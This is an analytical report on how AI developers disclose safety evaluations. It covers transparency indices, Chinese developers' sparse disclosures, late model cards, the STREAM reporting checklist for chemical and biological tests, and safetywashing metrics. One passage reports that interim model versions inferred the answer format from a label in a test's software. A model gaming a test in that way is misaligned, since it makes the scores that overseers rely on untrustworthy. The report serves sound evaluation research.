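The overall average halved in three years. Environmental reporting fell by far the most, from 1.71 to 0.23. Its largest drop in Reuel and colleagues' averages was from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, although they date the decline to after the third quarter of 2023. The score recovered a little in 2024 before falling again. Reporting on sensitive content changed much less.

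The average can fall without any company becoming more secretive, because the set of companies changes. A few research groups that documented their work carefully could dominate the 17 models of 2022, while the 74 models of 2024 could include many minor releases from companies that never documented much. Comparing each developer with its own past avoids this problem. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. These comparisons are better evidence than the yearly averages, although they cover only a few companies.

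In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the average for bias rose from 0.32 the quarter before to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, and the average for privacy rose from 0 to 0.64. But only 11 models came out that quarter, and three thorough documents would be enough to produce the whole rise in bias reporting, so it's too early to say whether developers have started reporting more on bias again. The average for environmental costs fell again that quarter, to 0.18, which makes that decline much harder to dismiss as noise.

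The Foundation Model Transparency Index also appears to show a decline. Its average score, based on 100 yes-or-no indicators, rose from 37 to 58 in 2024 and fell back to 40 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the compilers invited companies to submit reports about themselves, and companies used these to disclose previously unpublished information. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them, and it graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

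New entrants alone can lower an average. If ten companies stay at 58 and three newcomers score 20 each, the average drops to about 49, although no company has disclosed less than before. Harder indicators would lower it further. The published averages can't show how much of the real 18-point fall came from such changes and how much from companies withholding more. Rescoring the companies that were in both editions, on the indicators that both editions share, would separate the two. The Index is also of limited use for questions about safety testing because, as Reuel and colleagues note, it records evaluations of risk only in broad terms, such as whether a developer reports on unintentional harm.

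### Developers compared with outside evaluators

The largest gap in the study is between developers' own reports and outside evaluations. On the scale from 0 to 3, Reuel and colleagues give developers' reports an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations an average of 2.64. The 0.77 is higher than the 0.56 above, presumably because it includes what developers published after release. The gap held for all seven subjects in a statistical model that controlled for the year, the type of organisation and whether the weights were open. The log-odds ratios ranged from −2.22 to −4.66, so the odds of a developer's report reaching a higher level of detail were between about 9 and 106 times lower than an outside evaluation's.

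This comparison exaggerates the difference because of how the study collected its sources. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject by name, so a paper on bias was included because it tested for bias. They can't have marked such papers down for ignoring other subjects, such as carbon emissions, because the average would then have been far below 2.64. But they did mark down release documents for every subject the developer left out. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which are likely to explain their methods well. It would be fairer to compare outside papers on bias with release documents that report a bias test, and see which explain the test better. The published averages don't allow that comparison, but they do show that a reader who relies on release documents alone will learn very little about most of these subjects.

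Outsiders can't fill every gap. They can test a released model for stereotypes, but they need the developer to tell them how many people labelled the training data, in which countries and at what pay. Energy use is also hard to assess from outside. One interviewee said that a data centre's footprint depends on its location, and that some companies renting out computing power won't disclose even the postcode. In the study, outsiders paid most attention to American models, followed by Chinese ones, and the researchers think the main reason is the models' popularity. A less well-known model can therefore have a sparse release document and no outside tests to make up for it.

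### Why results go unpublished

The AI Index suggests several reasons for uneven reporting but doesn't include interviews with developers about them. Reuel and colleagues held ten such interviews in September 2025, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes, with people directly involved in building or evaluating models or in running the organisations that do so. Some worked for companies and others for non-profit developers.

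Commercial value came up as a strong motive for running evaluations. An employee of a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies test to comply with the rules and to decide which risks to accept. A company can do both without publishing its results, by judging internally whether a model is safe enough and showing the results only to regulators.

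Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. Interviewees said that companies work hard on toxic and offensive output because their business customers worry about embarrassment, and because corporate risk management already covers toxicity. This may be why release documents cover sensitive content better than any other subject. Bias doesn't have the same status, and one interviewee said that the company gave it reasonable attention but played it down because of the political climate. An interviewee also said that companies report nothing on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

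These accounts support the idea that developers report selectively, which the AI Index tables could not test. But the evidence doesn't show that developers hide bad scores on standard safety tests. Developers may find it easier to publish a toxicity score than a carbon emissions figure, because training can improve the score and a good one helps sell the model. Emissions figures do little to sell a model and tend to grow with model size.

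Another reason is that evaluations take money and staff time. One interviewee described designing new ways of measuring social impact as "incredibly time consuming", and another, from a non-profit, pointed to a shortage of researchers to do it. Developers also lack good methods for many subjects, which Reuel and colleagues think explains why privacy and labour receive so little coverage. But developers used to publish environmental figures regularly, so a lack of methods can't explain why they have largely stopped.

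The interviews offer less direct evidence about legal risk. The researchers observe that reporting is weakest where bad findings could create reputational or regulatory risk, and they recommend legal protection for developers who report in good faith. They add that datasheets, which are standardized descriptions of a model's training data, have not caught on, probably because companies fear revealing that they used data unlawfully. These inferences are reasonable, but the interview quotations they print are mostly about reputation, compliance and effort, with little about lawsuits.

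Ten interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is or whether it drove a particular company's decision. The researchers kept every interviewee anonymous, which probably made people more candid but prevents readers from checking an interviewee's explanation against their company's documents. The researchers also say the sample doesn't represent smaller organisations. They got fewer replies from outside Europe and North America, so the interviews are a poor guide to why Chinese developers publish so little.

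### The count of nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis examined the reporting of safety results, a narrower category than social-impact reporting. The Indian Express reports that the firm looked for specific results on every model that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

| Outcome | Releases | Share of 857 |
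|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 and the 813 add up to 844, which leaves 13 releases in neither group, possibly because they are borderline cases. Timing is also incomplete for some of the 31. Antipov (2026) writes in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that 16 models got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Another nine had results by launch, so SemiAnalysis may not have been able to date the remaining six.

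According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted a document as a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities for a named model. The researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports, and ignored general statements that a company had trained its model to be safe or had evaluated it. DeepSeek, for example, states publicly that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests. A remark of that kind in a release document would earn a 1 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used, but SemiAnalysis would not count it.

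SemiAnalysis also did not apply a result from one version of a model to another. A developer that publishes one model in eight sizes and reports safety tests only on the largest scores 12.5 percent, because only one of its eight releases counts. A developer that releases only the large model and reports the same tests scores 100 percent. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their percentages because they name and divide their models differently.

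The strict rule lowers the total, but it probably doesn't explain most of the missing results. Even if each of the 31 results could stand for ten releases, nearly two thirds of the 857 would still have none. Excluding the 116 research models would also make little difference. If all 31 results belonged to the other 741 models, which the companies built for use in products, the share would be 4.2 percent. Reporting is only slightly better for models that reason step by step before answering, which are among the most capable. According to Antipov, 93 percent of them had no published result, compared with 94.9 percent of all releases.

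Companies may test a model without publishing the result. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, stresses that the count measures public disclosure, not what the companies did internally. SemiAnalysis likewise limits its finding to the material it examined. Some Chinese testing clearly falls outside this count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025. But it anonymises most of the results it reports, including some that show high risks, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The anonymised results give customers little help in choosing between those models.

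The nine launch documents have little in common. Antipov writes that four covered how safely the model behaved and three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, came closest.

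Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Timing matters more for an open model than for one behind an API, because a developer can't recall weights after people download them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. The contents of xAI's card for Grok 4.5 also list CyberGym, so an American and a Chinese developer share at least one dangerous-capability test. Whether their scores are comparable depends on the test settings.

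The Indian Express points out that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major models, but nobody has applied this method to everything those companies released, including every small and specialised version. The 3.6 percent figure for China covers all releases, while a general impression of American system cards is based on the most prominent ones, so the two aren't comparable. The count is evidence that these nine companies publish little for each release, but it doesn't show how far they differ from their rivals.

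### Documents that arrive after the model

American developers have also released leading models before publishing their safety documents. People who choose a model in the meantime do so without that information, and outsiders have no chance to raise a problem before the public gets access.

Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, it had promised to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new model within the scope of the agreement. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow. It published a short card in mid-April. In June, it published a longer technical report that included tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

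Whether the Gemini card was late depends partly on what counts as the launch. Google said the documents were due when the model left its experimental phase. SemiAnalysis dated each Chinese release from its first public appearance, and under that rule the Gemini card would have been late. The choice of date matters because people can use an experimental model for real work, and calling it experimental doesn't change its risks.

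xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a model card, and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. Its public promises had been looser than Google's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, which is a less specific undertaking than a report for each model. The card for Grok 4 included the result on lying under pressure that xAI later used as the baseline for Grok 4.1. Until the card appeared, outsiders had no such figure from xAI for Grok 4.

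The delays also affect studies that count what developers report. A researcher who checked Grok 4 in July 2025 would have found no safety document, while one who checked in September would have found a model card with several results. Reuel and colleagues collected their documents between July and October 2025, so the search date could change the scores of recent releases. Recording the dates of both the model and the document, as SemiAnalysis did, avoids this problem.

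Reporting by the largest American companies has improved since then. xAI published the model card for Grok 4.1 alongside the model in November 2025. Google DeepMind published a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro in addition to the model card. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on their safety practices, relied on evidence collected up to 8 November 2025, just before both releases. It found that companies outside the leading group were still far behind on basic transparency.

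According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The institute found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Even when a system card is published on time and gives a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, readers can't tell without a numerical threshold whether that score was close to the level at which the company would have delayed the release.

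## Chemical and biological tests in three model reports

Outsiders could not compare the results of the chemical and biological weapons tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in spring 2025. Each company published different details about how it ran its tests, and none clearly explained how it used the scores to judge its model's danger. This ought to be the easiest safety risk on which to compare models, because all three companies test for it and used versions of the same virology benchmark that spring.

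### A checklist for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of what a developer should publish about each chemical or biological benchmark it uses. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Most of its authors work at METR, Stanford HAI, the policy research centre GovAI, or SecureBio, which also makes the virology benchmark. They took reporting guidelines in other fields, such as the CONSORT rules for clinical trials, as a precedent.

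The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, another member of the group, and merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two real reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. The finished standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

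| Group | Criteria | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would show it is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
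| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

A report earns half a point on each criterion for meeting a minimum requirement and another half for giving further details. Suppose a benchmark has 300 questions and a developer runs 100 of them. Reporting that the model answered 100 questions earns half a point. To get the full point, the developer must add that the complete test has 300 questions and explain how it chose the 100. A report that gives only a percentage earns nothing. The marker scores each benchmark separately, but scores the interpretation of results only once for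 the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's original paper includes human scores but the developer leaves them out of its report, the developer loses the points, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. The exception is hazardous details, which a developer can withhold without losing points if it confirms in the report that it has shown them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them.

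STREAM, like the scale that Reuel and colleagues used for release documents, measures how fully a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the marks to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without help from AI. Full marks for two reports would not make their scores comparable, because the questions, scoring rules and safeguards would often differ, but a reader could see whether they did.

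### How the three reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so low marks do not mean a company ignored the standard. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published nothing on their flagship models, or too little to mark.

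All three researchers helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of it. As a precaution, two of them marked most of the benchmarks separately, the whole group settled disagreements, and each company could object before the marks became final. Only one person did the initial marking for the Gemini report.

Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated markers, and merging these left 23 criteria. For eight of them, at least one report earned full credit on at least one benchmark. For another eight, reports earned partial credit at best, and no report earned any credit on the remaining seven. A report that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would earn 12 of 23 points.

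The marks for individual benchmarks were lower than that combined best practice suggests.

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (the report's highest mark) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The virology test and WMDP (joint highest) | 5 of 19 |

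The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test. Google DeepMind's total is 19 because its benchmarks were multiple-choice, which removes the three criteria on marking, and it published no human comparison, which replaces three criteria with two. The two rows for o3 show that a company can describe one test much more fully than another in the same document.

All three companies used the virology test, so it best shows how their reports differ. The next table lists the details they gave about that test, along with three details that none of them gave for any benchmark.

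| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sample question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| A full account of elicitation for any benchmark | No | No | No |
| The evidence that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The gaps in the upper two rows would be easy to fix, because each company left out something that a rival had shown how to publish. Many of the missing details are already public, and a developer could copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from the benchmark's own paper.

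A sample question matters most for a private test, because readers have no other way to learn what the test involves. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but described them only in general terms. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to reason and plan, and a high score would mean something quite different in each case.

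Elicitation is what testers do to get a model's best performance, such as trying different prompts or giving it tools. Without a full account of it, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. On the last row, Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the model.

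### Comparing Gemini with human experts

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six benchmarks but omitted human scores. The new model did somewhat better on each benchmark, but readers could not tell whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. With the expert scores included, what had looked like steady progress looked like roughly expert performance on all six.

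This correction also has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose. Gemini took a version of the virology test in which it picked one answer from a list, while the human experts took a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, with no credit for a partial list. With five options, a random guess would be right one time in five on Gemini's version and about one time in 31 on the experts' version, which has 31 possible combinations (2⁵ − 1, leaving out the empty one). The comparison therefore makes Gemini look better against the experts than it would if both had taken the same version.

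The choice of version also changed how OpenAI's own models compared. In OpenAI's o3 report, which used the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio later tested them on the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier version may have been close to saturation. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after the o3 report. But OpenAI clearly explained its changes to ProtocolQA, and a similar note here would have warned readers that the version mattered.

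### Whether the scores support the conclusions

A report could satisfy most of STREAM without explaining why the company thought its model was safe. Zach Stein-Perlman makes this more serious criticism in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, arguing that the scores often look high and that companies usually do not explain why such scores indicate safety.

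His case against OpenAI is the simplest. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them at its High level. It reported four biology tests for o3. OpenAI described one as reaching saturation, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat the experts. Those results do not rule out a dangerous capability, and OpenAI gave no reason for concluding that o3 fell just short of one.

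Google DeepMind explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key steps. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released alongside Opus 4, was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so this did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described its LAB-Bench test as saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it did not repeat the warning and said only that its models were below the threshold.

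Stein-Perlman also thinks that weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. He says he chose these examples because they were bad, and neither concerns biology. They show how large the effect can be, but not how often companies underestimate their models.

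Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' biological tests for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and asked what the tests could show even if developers reported them perfectly. They argue that a low score on a public benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. By June 2025, models had beaten the experts on most of the public benchmarks and were close to the maximum score, so those tests could neither provide reassurance nor establish that the danger was real.

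Ho and Berg considered the virology test by far the most informative of the three public benchmarks that companies used most. Its questions target practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, whereas WMDP often resembles a science quiz and LAB-Bench covers biology research in general. They also described the view of people who doubt that chatbots add much biological risk, who argue that the real obstacles are hands-on skill and access to laboratories. The companies' tests barely examined either. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that it described as precautionary.

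Stein-Perlman and the Epoch AI reviewers, Ho and Berg, agree that the published scores could not show that these models were safe. Stein-Perlman wants a company that declares its model safe to explain why strong results don't count against that claim. Ho and Berg think that even with a full explanation, much of the uncertainty would remain until someone ran harder tests, including trials in real laboratories.

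STREAM addresses part of Stein-Perlman's complaint. It asks developers to state in advance which scores would indicate danger, how much each test contributed to the conclusion, and what would have changed it. But a marker checks only that these statements are present and have some justification. Stein-Perlman calls two of Anthropic's thresholds for Claude 4 "absurd", and a company could earn points for an absurd threshold if it published it with a brief reason.

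### Secrecy and other reasons for thin reports

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker get past them too. Published test questions could end up in the training data of later models, which would ruin the test. Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable.

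Secrecy does not explain most of the gaps, however. Google DeepMind left out human scores on the virology test that SecureBio had already published. Ho and Berg give another example from Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, in which people using only the internet scored 25 percent. One of the trial's thresholds for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that baseline, or 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100 percent. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, although doing so would not help anyone make a weapon.

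Developers can also protect sensitive details while still giving readers some information. In a 2024 study, OpenAI published test questions with the dangerous parts blacked out, and a single redacted question would do little to contaminate a large benchmark. For details that must stay private, STREAM proposes a statement from an independent body. Such a statement can assure readers that the testing was sound, but it doesn't let them compare one company's test with another's.

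Time pressure may better explain some omissions. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several internal teams and outside testers contributing. This is why the STREAM criteria cover how long staff had to consider the results before release. Many of the criteria take only a few sentences to satisfy, so writing them up is little work compared with running the tests.

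Incentives could also play a part. A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has some reason to test lightly or report little. Ho and Berg therefore put more trust in outside testers. But outside tests of biological risk were less frequent, and the testers sometimes did not name the models. As a result, nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable overall.

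Setting conditions in advance is also difficult because a company may judge risk by weighing many kinds of evidence together, and a simple rule may not capture how it does so. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a company publish examples of results that would have raised its risk estimate, while staying free to change its mind.

### System cards from 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, though progress has not been steady. Ho and Berg found the biology section of the o3 report substantially shorter than those for earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is much fuller. For the High level, which concerns help for novices, OpenAI reports four tests and bases the threshold for each on the performance of human experts.

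| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column accounts for refusals, which the older reports handled poorly. Astra refuses some questions because of its safety training, so its raw score can understate what it knows. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit. On the 60-question test, this raises Astra's score from 38 to 54 and moves it from below the threshold to above it. If another developer's model refused just as often and that developer published only the raw score, the model would appear to fall well short of expert level.

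OpenAI also now uses SecureBio's recommended scoring for the virology test, and says so. This makes the new score easier to interpret but not comparable with the one in OpenAI's earlier report. SecureBio's figure of 44 percent for o3 comes from testing much closer to the way OpenAI tested Astra. Comparing Astra's 55.78 percent with the earlier 59 percent for o3 would make the newer model look slightly worse.

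The card does well against STREAM on the number of questions, the answer format, the source of the questions and the use of human scores, but it has gaps elsewhere. OpenAI includes no sample question for any of the four tests and doesn't identify who or what marked the answers in the two open-ended ones. It describes elicitation only in general terms, stating that it tried various methods, including different prompts and software set-ups. It gives the virologists' average score but doesn't explain that they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, as Ho and Berg report. STREAM counts only what is in the report itself, so those details would be missing.

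OpenAI links scores to conclusions more clearly for Astra than it did for o3. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, so OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution. It says laboratory studies could still change this conclusion. For the more serious Critical level, which includes helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, OpenAI set thresholds on four other tests. Astra crossed none of them, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical.

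Readers still can't work out a general rule from this. Crossing three thresholds was enough for High and crossing none was too few for Critical, but OpenAI does not explain what crossing one or two would have meant. That matters because a somewhat lower threshold on a single Critical test could have produced a crossing. On one of these tests, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary and based on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. For the other three, OpenAI says that setting a threshold was difficult and that it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

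OpenAI also disclosed a fault in one of its tests. Each question had five options and one right answer, but the model was not supposed to know that only one was right. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test's software. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. Outsiders would have difficulty discovering such faults, and disclosing them helps readers decide how much weight to give a score.

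In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It assessed the model's chemical and biological risk as no higher than that of Mythos 5, and applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Stein-Perlman criticised a similar argument about Sonnet 4, and both arguments are reassuring only if the evidence about the comparison model is sound. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model would give limited extra help to people otherwise unable to make chemical or biological weapons, and noted its uncertainty about that judgment. Reporting such uncertainty is part of the STREAM standard.

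*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that this later Mythos model probably falls short of CB-2. The reviewers were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Most of Anthropic's case rests on the judgment of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, so a company could follow it completely and still publish little about the evidence behind its conclusion.

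The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one automated test. Human participants were told to spend up to two or three hours on the task, while the model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text a model processes. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the resources. They could make this comparison because Anthropic had published both limits. STREAM was intended to allow this kind of scrutiny through detailed reporting.

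The reviewers' main concern was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. For other risks, including the model acting on its own, the company had given outside organisations a near-final version. SecureBio had also reviewed one of Anthropic's recent risk reports, so an outside check on biological evidence was feasible. STREAM relies on such checks when a developer keeps hazardous details private.

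No developer appears to have stated publicly that it follows STREAM. OpenAI does not mention the standard in its description of Astra's biology tests, although it publishes many of the details that STREAM calls for. If a developer adopted STREAM by name, readers could check its reports against a fixed list and more easily notice if a later report left something out.

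## How the choice of metric changes which model looks safer

Even if every developer fully described its tests, each would still choose which results to publish. For example, two hypothetical models could be scored on the same four tests under the same settings, with higher scores being better.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 95% |
| Jailbreaks resisted on the first attempt | 98% | 94% |
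| Harmless requests answered | 82% | 96% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 80% | 88% |

Developer A publishes its refusal and jailbreak scores, and developer B publishes the other two scores. All the scores are accurate, and each model beats its rival on every test its developer reports. The two release documents have no test in common, so readers can't use them to compare the models, and each document makes its own model look safer.

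Readers who saw all four scores could still disagree about which model is safer. Model B has the higher average, 93.25 to Model A's 89.75, but a company building a homework helper for children might care mostly about refusals and jailbreaks and prefer A.

Real models produce mixed results like these. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most helpful model with legitimate security work but the least likely to refuse malicious requests. Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without web access and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so it looks better or worse than Sonnet 5 depending on which share is reported. When Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet 5.5 came out ahead of Sonnet 5 but behind the other Claude models it tested.

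### Safety tests that track general capability

A metric can also mislead because it mostly measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the title term as presenting capability gains as safety gains. They checked whether more capable models simply scored better on each of a range of safety benchmarks.

Each model's capability score is a weighted combination of its results on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, after each benchmark is rescaled to the same average and spread. Principal component analysis sets the weights by finding the combination along which the models differ most. For 26 chat models, the score captured 70.8 percent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model from Mistral AI, scored 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model from Alibaba, scored −7.56.

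The next step was to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, four models' ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 4. This makes ρ equal to 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80 percent. They reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

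| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions whose text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes in American English | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
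| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions whose text does not settle the answer | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA followed general capability about as closely as the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, follow each other. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between those two sections. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability.

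The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer that trained a larger model in 2024 could expect its TruthfulQA score to improve and its WMDP score to worsen. Publishing only the TruthfulQA score would make the larger model look safer.

BBQ shows that the choice of metric can matter within a single benchmark. In the earlier taxi example, the longer version of the scene contains the answer, so it mostly tests reading. BBQ includes such questions as a check on the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had presented accuracy on the unambiguous ones as a safety result. They doubt that advice from a benchmark's makers will prevent such uses, and want benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

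Some metrics for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, can also follow capability. Suppose model X answers 90 percent of questions correctly and always claims to be 80 percent sure, while model Y answers 60 percent correctly and always claims to be 60 percent sure. Y is perfectly calibrated, so it looks better on a metric that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, on which lower is better, adds the square of that gap to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. X gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and Y gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, so X looks better. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU, against 20.1 percent for a measure of the gap alone.

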